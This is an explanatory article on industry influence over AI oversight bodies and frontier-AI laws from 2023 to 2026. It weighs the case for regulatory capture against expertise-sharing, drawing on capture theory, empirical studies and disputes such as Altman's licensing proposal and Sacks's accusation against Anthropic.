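# Industry influence on AI oversight bodies and legislation, 2023 to 2026: capture or expertise-sharing?

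## The oversight bodies, the bills and the meaning of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics have applied the idea to artificial intelligence since 2023, when governments founded the first public bodies to test advanced AI models and began to draft the first laws on them. Developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral that train advanced general-purpose models, played a large part in both. They lobbied on the bills, paid for political campaigns and exchanged staff with government. They also supplied the models and much of the knowledge that outsiders needed to test them. Some observers think the industry is taking over its overseers. Others think the safety rules themselves suit the leading developers and burden their rivals. A third group sees ordinary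 politics, along with a supply of expertise that governments badly lack.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Legislators define them by the computing power used in training, cost or the developer's revenue.

### Who watches the developers

Three public bodies matter most here, in London, Washington and Brussels. Only the one in Brussels has legal power over a developer.

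Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before and after release, researches safeguards and briefs ministers. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described it as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025 and told Parliament that its work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", although the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the first things to test. The institute reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Developers grant that access by agreement.

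This may change. In October 2026, ministers tabled a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026).

The American counterpart is a small unit inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. The latest name probably follows from a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal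 agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes this change in wording.

The institute's work has changed less than its name. It originally tested new models with companies and worked on standards, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The tasks listed on NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still include voluntary agreements with developers, help with voluntary standards, and unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But NIST also describes the unit as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and asks it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. So the same office examines an industry and defends it abroad. Elected politicians openly gave it both jobs, so a friendly tone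 towards developers doesn't by itself show that they have captured the staff.

The unit has no power over companies. No one at a developer or elsewhere in the federal government is legally required to listen to it, as the news site Transformer pointed out in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The government can still act by other means, as it did in 2026 when the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models. According to Transformer, the unit was only peripherally involved in that decision. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the unit in statute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The unit's regular allocation is $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts that at about an eighth of the British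 institute's.

The EU AI Office is a department of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Through the Office, the Commission can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly the Commission will use them.

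The limited enforceable AI regulation in the United States comes mostly from the states. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and lets the attorney general sue large developers that fail to report or make false statements. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Schwartz, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

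### The main measures, 2024 to 2026

Such state laws have made preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, a fight of its own. A bipartisan draft in Congress, published in early June 2026, would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Two of the state laws had not yet taken effect by early December 2026. New York's starts on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Illinois's takes effect at the start of the same year. Illinois was the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

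| Date | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | EU AI Act | Entered into force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, enforcement of them in August 2026 |
| 29 September 2024 | California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it; it would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown for the costliest models |
| 1 July 2025 | Ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws | The Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 |
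| 29 September 2025 | California SB 53 | Newsom signed it; since January 2026 large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days |
| 11 December 2025 | Federal executive order against state AI laws | President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court |
| 19 December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Governor Hochul signed it; from 2027 large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
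| 2 June 2026 | Federal executive order 14409 on model testing | Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for government access to new models |
| Early June 2026 | Federal discussion draft on AI | A bipartisan text proposed temporary preemption of certain state AI laws |
| July 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Governor Pritzker signed it; it takes effect in 2027, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

The June 2026 order shows how light the federal approach is. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order expressly rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or preclearance.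 The Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security lead the design of the scheme and consult Commerce, which houses the testing unit. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official later said the scheme was final.

No measure in the table requires a public body to approve a frontier model before its release. An AI developer ordinarily publishes a safety framework, reports incidents and releases models when it likes, whereas a drug company needs the regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine. In the textbook case of regulatory capture, an official uses a power leniently. Officials still have few such powers over AI, so much of the argument about capture concerns rules that legislators dropped, weakened or never wrote.

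### What capture means

The economist George Stigler set out the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation, contrary to the common assumption that the public imposes it to protect itself. The state can keep out new competitors, hold prices up, hinder substitute products and pay subsidies, which firms cannot do for themselves. Politicians supply these favours in return for votes and money. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for its benefit.

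Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, especially on short journeys, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks, and where rail journeys were long and railways faced less competition from trucks. Road quality mattered too, so engineering explained part of the difference between states, but far from all of it.

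Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a few firms can beat millions of voters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs each of 100 million households $3 a year and brings four companies $50 million each. The public loses $300 million and the companies gain $200 million, leaving the country $100 million poorer. Yet no household will spend an evening on a consultation paper to save $3, and each can hope that another will. Each company has reason to spend up to $50 million a year to keep the rule, and four companies can easily coordinate. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Stigler and Olson to argue that the largest technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson proposes leaving AI mostly to the general law of contracts, injuries and fraud.

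That remedy follows only if capture does so much damage that having no rule is better than having a captured one. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that writers on the subject have been too quick to assume this, and too quick to see capture at all. It defines capture as regulation that repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's because of the industry's own intent and action. By this definition, an official who goes easy on companies out of a sincere belief in free markets, or because voters elected a government that promised to do so, may be making a mistake, but this alone is not evidence of capture.

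They then distinguished strong capture from weak capture. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than having no such regulation, so the practical advice is to abolish it. US airline regulation is a fair example. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge, and Stigler observed that in more than thirty years it had not let in a single new major carrier. After Congress began to dismantle the system in 1978, new airlines entered and fares fell in real terms. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation without cancelling it, so the advice is to repair the regulation. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the state's dental board, and the board ordered beauticians and kiosk owners to stop whitening teeth, which they did for less than dentists charged. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the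 board had no automatic immunity from competition law. Patients are still better off with licensed dentists than with no licensing at all, so the sensible response was to fix the board.

Both of those examples involve rules that keep rivals out. Carpenter and Moss called the opposite corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens, delays or removes rules that bind it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a familiar case. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying aircraft to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, investigators for a House committee reported in 2020 that the regulator's managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

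People worry about both kinds of capture in AI, sometimes with the same company. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States, who mainly feared the corrosive kind: no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that attends to some goals at the expense of others. Dickinson fears rules that entrench the incumbents. A developer that lobbies to kill a safety bill fits the first fear, while one that lobbies to pass such a bill may fit the second, so it is important to specify the kind of capture before counting cases.

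Companies can influence a regulator without pressuring it or lying to it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described information capture as control over a regulator's decisions gained through the volume, complexity or selection of the information supplied to it. Under a well-meant rule, an American agency that drafts a regulation must consider the significant comments it receives, or a court may strike the regulation down. Little stops a company from sending thousands of technical pages, which take the agency time to read and make taking part more expensive for everyone else, until groups with small budgets give up and officials hear from only one side. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), by Wagner and two co-authors, examined 90 American rules on toxic air pollution. Industry had sent about four-fifths of the comments,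 and roughly half the rules had drawn no comments from public-interest groups.

Cultural capture is even harder to identify. James Kwak introduced the term in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book to explain why American financial regulators had trusted the banks so much before the 2008 crash. Kwak argued that regulators can come to share the industry's outlook without any bribe or promise of a job. They adopt the views of people they identify with, people whose status they admire, and people they meet often. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had failed to foresee the crisis. Beim's report described a habit of deference to the banks, and one employee reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job. Researchers have difficulty distinguishing regulators who agree with industry because of social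 contact and admiration from those who agree because industry is right.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who recognised most of these routes in AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss, and 13 named open advocacy. Ten pointed to academic capture, the dependence of university research on industry. Nine named the management of information, and seven named cultural capture through status. These are informed suspicions from a small group, useful as a list of places to look, but they do not measure how often these routes worked.

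### Why AI is a likely case

Under Olson's logic, small groups with a lot at stake have an advantage, and frontier AI fits this pattern very well. A handful of companies train the leading models. One clause on liability or state law can be worth a great deal to each of them, while the benefits of a safety rule are spread thinly over everyone, including people not yet born.

Because the technology changes quickly, a legislator who wants to define a dangerous model by its computing power needs to know how much the next generation will use, and the people who know work for the developers. The law professor Gary Marchant argues that existing agencies lack the authority, expertise and resources to regulate emerging technologies comprehensively. Dickinson cites this as one reason agencies turn to industry experts for guidance.

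AI developers also hold information that regulators cannot get on their own. An inspector can sample a river without the factory's help, but nobody can examine an unreleased model unless its developer grants access, and the developer decides how much. In a 2023 paper, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged that most evaluations of advanced AI took place inside the top companies, and that outsiders, including governments, could not verify the results. The department gave this as the reason for founding the institute, and it is a good reason. But the institute's access still depends on the goodwill of those same companies, and Wagner's and Kwak's accounts give reason to worry about that kind of dependence.

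All this makes capture likely. It does not establish that capture has happened, and the theory has been wrong before. The airlines of the 1970s were few, well organised and mostly opposed to deregulation, and they lost. Developers do not all want the same thing either: what protects a company with a large compliance department may hurt one that gives its models away. There is a further problem, which seems to me underrated in the literature's more confident moments, though 

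it is a simple one: the conditions that invite capture are also the conditions under which a government most needs outside help. An office that knows little about a fast-moving technology in private hands will have to talk to the people who build it, whether or not they are steering it.

Contact between AI companies and public bodies is weak evidence of either capture or expertise-sharing, because both produce the same meetings, hires and marked-up drafts. Expertise-sharing is the supply of knowledge, staff or access that improves a public body's decisions by its own standards, and telling it apart from capture requires evidence beyond the contact itself. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, according to the institute's website. Her move can be read as bringing an industry's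 outlook into the top of government, or as giving the government someone who knows from the inside how a developer works. A minister who meets a chief executive may be taking instructions or asking hard questions. If a developer comments on a draft bill and the definition of "frontier model" becomes narrower, the edit may have corrected a technical error or exempted the company from the law, and the wording would be the same in either case.

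## The view that developers are capturing AI oversight

A single meeting or hire is consistent with either capture or expertise-sharing. Some researchers argue that there have now been a great many of them, and that they mostly push the rules in one direction. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Trinity College Dublin, makes this case at the greatest length. It describes large AI companies and governments as partners in weakening regulation, and calls for policymakers and the public to treat the matter "as an emergency".

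Much of their case concerns what governments have done. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for deregulation in October 2025. On this account, the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also weakened it until protections for human rights became optional. Voters seem to disagree with this direction. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and objects that a handful of executives and officials are deciding the matter in "backroom meetings". More than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI, according to Tanglis and O’Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*. If the public asks for rules, the industry lobbies against them and they are not adopted, the simplest explanation is that the lobbying worked.

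### What 100 news articles showed

Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms that count as capture and grouped them into five categories. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports on AI regulation, and the team compared these reports with research on the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; private meetings; political contributions |
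| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, meaning moves between industry and government; officials with shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting technical standards without outsiders; rallying small firms against a bill |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misreading existing law; retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research; playing down harms; governments repeating the industry's framing |

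They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum, and used these to check their list of mechanisms. They sampled the other 75 from 181 relevant Reuters stories on AI policy. These stories came from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

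Working separately, two team members read each article, chose mechanisms from the list, copied out the passages that supported their choices, and noted any argument that someone in the article had used to justify the conduct. They then compared notes and dropped any mechanism they couldn't agree on.

One article, for example, reported the launch of a "consent or pay" scheme, in which users either pay a fee or let a company process their personal data. The annotators recorded this as misinterpretation of the law because they thought the company had bent the legal requirements to look compliant rather than ignoring them altogether. Another article presented the French developer Mistral's partnership with Helsing, a German defence start-up, as a bid for closer ties with the German government. One annotator labelled this economic coercion of government and the other did not. The team then narrowed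 the definition of coercion to explicit threats and removed the label.

Cédric O is a clear example of the revolving door between government and industry. A former French minister for digital affairs, he became a shareholder in Mistral and an adviser to it. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 independently brought up his case and described him as lobbying for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. But the Act as passed does impose duties on providers of general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. O's change of jobs does not show that he captured the legislation, which would require evidence of what the Act would have contained without him.

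Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 170 of them in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles contained none. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Nearly half the articles also contained a justification, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15) and appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race.

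These numbers are less reliable than they look. Before discussing the articles, the annotators had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had no mechanisms in common for 35. Discussion corrects slips, but with so much initial disagreement, another pair of readers might well have reached a different total. The 25 articles from the private forum also can't show how common capture is, because the researchers had collected them for being about capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles and in 3% of the Reuters ones.

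The Reuters sample is a better guide, and 64 of its 75 articles contained at least one mechanism. Still, reporters write about disputes, lawsuits and summits, and rarely about routine expertise-sharing, such as a developer's engineer correcting a mistake in a government test. News coverage also underrepresents lobbying, which is usually quiet when it succeeds. That may be why Reuters reported so little of it.

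A bigger difficulty is that the researchers count conduct that may not be capture. A company that trains a model on pirated books may be breaking the law, but doing so does not steer a regulator, so it is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. A minister who repeats the industry's line may have believed it before meeting anyone from the industry. The annotators also had 27 categories for capture but none for useful advice, so if an article described a company giving officials sound technical information in a private meeting, the meeting would still fit one of the capture categories.

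Birhane and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that their study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it cannot connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. On lawbreaking, they reply that companies that repeatedly break rules without enforcement in effect write their own law. This is fair where a regulator could have acted and chose not to, but the claim needs evidence about the regulator's choice. Their count is good evidence that the industry tries many forms of influence at once, but it can't support the word "emergency", which depends on how often the attempts succeed. Researchers may learn more by examining what reaches officials, as *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) does with the evidence in public comments.

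### What the experts feared

Wei and colleagues had defined capture more strictly two years earlier. Their definition requires both industry influence and a policy outcome against the public interest, so successful lobbying for a good law does not count. Most of the experts they interviewed in January and February 2024 did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI was captured, but they were worried about the amount of industry influence they already saw.

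In the interviews, experts who pointed to agenda-setting described companies telling politicians that regulation would give China the lead, or publishing voluntary safety policies that later became the starting point for legislation. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better numbers and everyone else has to argue on their terms. They said advocacy went on in private meetings and at salon dinners. On academic capture, one expert said that companies can find academics who already agree with them and give them a professorship or a seat on an advisory board, without having to pay anyone to change their mind. One example of information management was OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

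The experts feared weak regulation in the form of exemptions written for particular companies, self-regulation in place of law, or duties that fall on the businesses using a model rather than on its developer. One recalled how long Facebook had allowed racially targeted housing advertisements and feared equally lax enforcement for AI. Only three discussed the use of rules to hold back competitors. One of those three thought the idea of regulatory barriers made little sense because a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most rivals out.

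The researchers chose interviewees for their expertise in AI policy, not for any existing worry about capture. They found them through published lists, web searches and referrals, and aimed for a range of political views. But they approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, and only two interviewees had a background in Congress. The interviewer also showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the number of experts who named each one partly reflects what was in the table.

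The experts also disagreed about what AI regulation should achieve, a deeper problem that better sampling would not have solved. Together they named 14 goals. Nearly all of them included preventing harm, but they differed on innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and many other goals. Two experts could therefore agree on who had lobbied for a statute and still disagree about whether it was captured.

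The remedies that Wei and colleagues propose don't depend on settling this. They want more technical staff in government and civil society, research funding from outside the industry, and outside groups to be involved before a bill is drafted. They also favour stricter ethics rules on the jobs officials take after leaving government, though they warn that government needs people who know the industry. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure rules would be enough, and many thought that no targeted measure could do much about cultural capture. The proposal for technical staff looks the strongest, since an office that can run its own tests has less need to take a company's word, whatever the company's motives.

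Birhane and colleagues would go further. They recommend binding rules, modelled on tobacco control, for how officials and companies may deal with each other, along with lawsuits, protest and public campaigns. The tobacco model fits AI testing less well, because a testing body that kept its distance from developers would not see a model until after its release. Health officials lose little by keeping cigarette companies at a distance, since they can buy cigarettes in a shop.

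### Whose framing prevailed in the Senate

Agenda-setting is hard to observe in private, but some of it happens in public hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) coded transcripts of the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony. Leach found three recurring ideas that industry witnesses promoted and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies building it are advancing American values.

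The best example concerns AI's benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating that caveat. He also said that a pause in AI development, which some experts had requested, was not going to happen. Leach argues that this sense of inevitability meant senators did not have to consider stronger measures.

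Other examples are less convincing, because the senators spoke first. Leach pairs Senator Cory Booker's remark that the AI genie is out of the bottle with a similar one by Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. Senator Chris Coons also argued at the first hearing for AI that strengthens open societies against the Chinese model, before several of the industry statements he is supposed to have echoed. Americans were using the genie image and discussing Chinese competition long before 2023, and senators and executives may have picked up the same phrases from the same places.

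Leach also overstates the case in describing the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry. The study counts ten of sixteen participants as industry in one place and gives a total of 21 witnesses in another. Leach's own list for the first five hearings puts eight of 17 witnesses in the technology industry, and three of those eight ran small companies concerned with deepfakes. The list labels two more as both academics and industry figures, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The sixth hearing was for insiders, and its witnesses included Helen Toner, who had voted to remove Altman while on OpenAI's board, and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired. Industry did have the largest share of seats, and no trade union or civil-rights group testified at the first five hearings, which supports Leach's broader complaint about who was missing.

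In September 2023 Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework for an AI law with an independent licensing body. Congress did not enact it. The framework was much stricter than the light regulation most industry witnesses wanted, which suggests that the testimony had not constrained the senators. But Altman had himself proposed licensing in May, so the framework doesn't prove their independence either.

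### Safety research as an argument against law

Developers can resist a law without denying that AI is dangerous by saying that nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) draws on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways companies can reduce the burden of a law, which are designing a product so that a rule doesn't apply to it and getting the rule changed. Yew and Judge argue that companies can use privacy and safety technology to do both. In 2021, for instance, Google told the European Commission that certain privacy techniques would make it difficult to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required. A company that never handles the raw data has none to give regulators, and its reason for not handling the data sounds like consumer protection.

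Yew and Judge argue that developers treat evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, as good enough to justify self-regulation but too immature to justify a statute. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and urged it to help that science mature. The following year Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California that this nascency was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". But both companies base their voluntary safety frameworks on the same kind of test, promising stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic has described its evaluations as "strong evidence" of what a model can do. Since any test can be improved, Yew and Judge argue, the right moment for a statute may never arrive.

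The charge of inconsistency is weaker than the loop suggests. Anthropic's praise for its tests dates from 2025 and the claim that the science was immature from 2024, and the science may have improved in between. A company can also reasonably use a rough test in a policy it can revise next month while objecting to writing the same test into a law that takes years to amend. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people, and they agree that officials need technical expertise to check what the industry tells them. They mostly show companies making an argument. They come closest to showing an effect with open-source software, which Google asked the EU to leave outside the AI Act in 2021. The final Act did exempt many open-source systems, but many programmers and academics with no stake in Google wanted that too, so it is unclear whose request succeeded.

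The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, puts the same suspicion in broader political terms. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that fears of catastrophe brought governments and developers closer together and drew attention away from harms that AI already causes, and that most of the resulting safety work was "voluntary and industry-led". Its best evidence is OpenAI's change of position. Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but this general support placed no burden on the company. Fifteen months later, OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which was aimed at a narrow class of the most advanced models and was the first serious bill that would have burdened it.

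The capture view is less persuasive about the testing bodies. The AI Now Institute cites the US AI Safety Institute's agreements with Anthropic and work with Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations, as signs that government had let industry lead. But the AI Safety Institute had no legal powers, so it could hardly have examined an unreleased model without such an agreement.

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "insight forums" on AI in 2023. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, also called these forums "a stalling tactic". No comprehensive AI law followed, but Congress had already failed for years to pass a general privacy law without holding any such forums, so it is hard to tell from the outside whether the delay was deliberate.

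Defenders of the capture view also argue that the people demanding proof often control the evidence. The White House has not published its framework for the voluntary review of new models before release, and only the participating companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, know the details. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, objects that the public therefore "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see who helped to shape the framework. Security may be a good reason to keep the details of a hacking test from potential attackers, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold the names of the organisations that helped to write the rules.

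## The view that safety rules serve the leading developers

Other critics think the leading developers want strict safety rules, or can at least accept them, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. On this view, warnings that AI might cause a catastrophe help bring about licences and legal duties that protect the companies giving the warnings, much as weight limits on trucks protected the railways in Stigler's study.

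### Altman's licensing agency

The argument developed around Sam Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, including one of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would audit the results. When Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people.

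Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading developers. Start-ups, researchers and open-source projects could work under a lighter framework, he said, though they would still have to "comply with things". He suggested that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to set, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create new biological agents. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, agreed and also warned of regulatory capture through rules so heavy "that only the big players can do it". Altman also saw some benefit in a concentrated industry, because the government would have fewer companies to watch. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not want a new agency and asked instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

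The timing made people suspicious because, twelve days earlier, a leaked memo by a Google engineer had argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open-source models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-hosting company Hugging Face, compared a licence to train a model to a licence to write code. According to Fortune (2023), the investor Bill Gurley said in a talk that incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". OpenAI had given Gurley some grounds for this claim. Its chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, thought that publishing very powerful models would be dangerous, but Fortune also quoted him as saying that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

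Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, gave the best-known version of this view in a June 2023 essay. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers". Fortune (2023) explained that Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they believed alcohol was sinful, and bootleggers gained from it by selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's essay, sincere safety campaigners are the Baptists and the chief executives who call for regulation are the bootleggers. The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* quotes his warning that big companies might use incorrect claims about risk to set up a government-protected cartel.

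Two well-known AI scientists made similar accusations that autumn. According to Futurism, Yann LeCun, then at Meta, said Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source.

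The accusers had interests too. Meta released its models for free, so a rule against publishing powerful models would have hurt it badly. By December 2023, Meta and IBM openly disagreed with Google and Microsoft about which kind of regulation to ask for, according to Fortune (2023). The dispute was partly between large companies, so "big against small" describes it poorly.

### How a shared cost can help the larger firm

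Steven Salop and David Scheffman gave the underlying mechanism its usual name in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Some competitors will raise their prices or close, and the company can win their customers. In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small mining company accused the large coal producers of agreeing with the miners' union on high wages for the whole industry. The large mines used more machinery and fewer workers per tonne, so they could afford these wages more easily.

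Many safety duties are close to fixed costs. Writing a safety framework, running the tests and paying the auditors costs a company roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all this comes to $10 million a year. The table applies that invented figure to three developers. The first two are also invented. The third has revenue of $65 billion a year, about Anthropic's pace in August 2026, a figure that Kahn (2026) gives in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

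| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Same cost, with firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| Middling | $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Large | $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

Without a revenue threshold, the rule costs the small developer 650 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the large one. Suppose the small developer closes, half its revenue moves to the large one, and the large one keeps 40 cents of each new dollar as profit. The large developer then gains $20 million a year from a rule that costs it $10 million. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small developer stays open and the large one is $10 million worse off. Much of the dispute therefore depends on where legislators set the threshold.

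A threshold addresses only part of the concern, because it does not help mid-sized developers, which may be the most likely to grow into serious rivals. Delay could also matter more than paperwork, since a start-up with one product and eight months of cash cannot wait for a licence as long as a company with ten other models on sale. The agency Altman proposed would have created this problem, though none of the state laws does.

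Open models are an even harder case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers often cannot monitor how people use a model once they have published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. They also cannot guarantee its safeguards, because anyone with the weights can remove them. A strict duty to do either would amount to a ban on publishing weights, and even a rich company could not comply by spending more.

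### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and an investor with his own technology holdings, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to a speech on "appropriate fear" that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025). The speech, as quoted by 404 Media, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

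Clark called the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported in *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), published a week later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was too slow. He said the bill exempted any company with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

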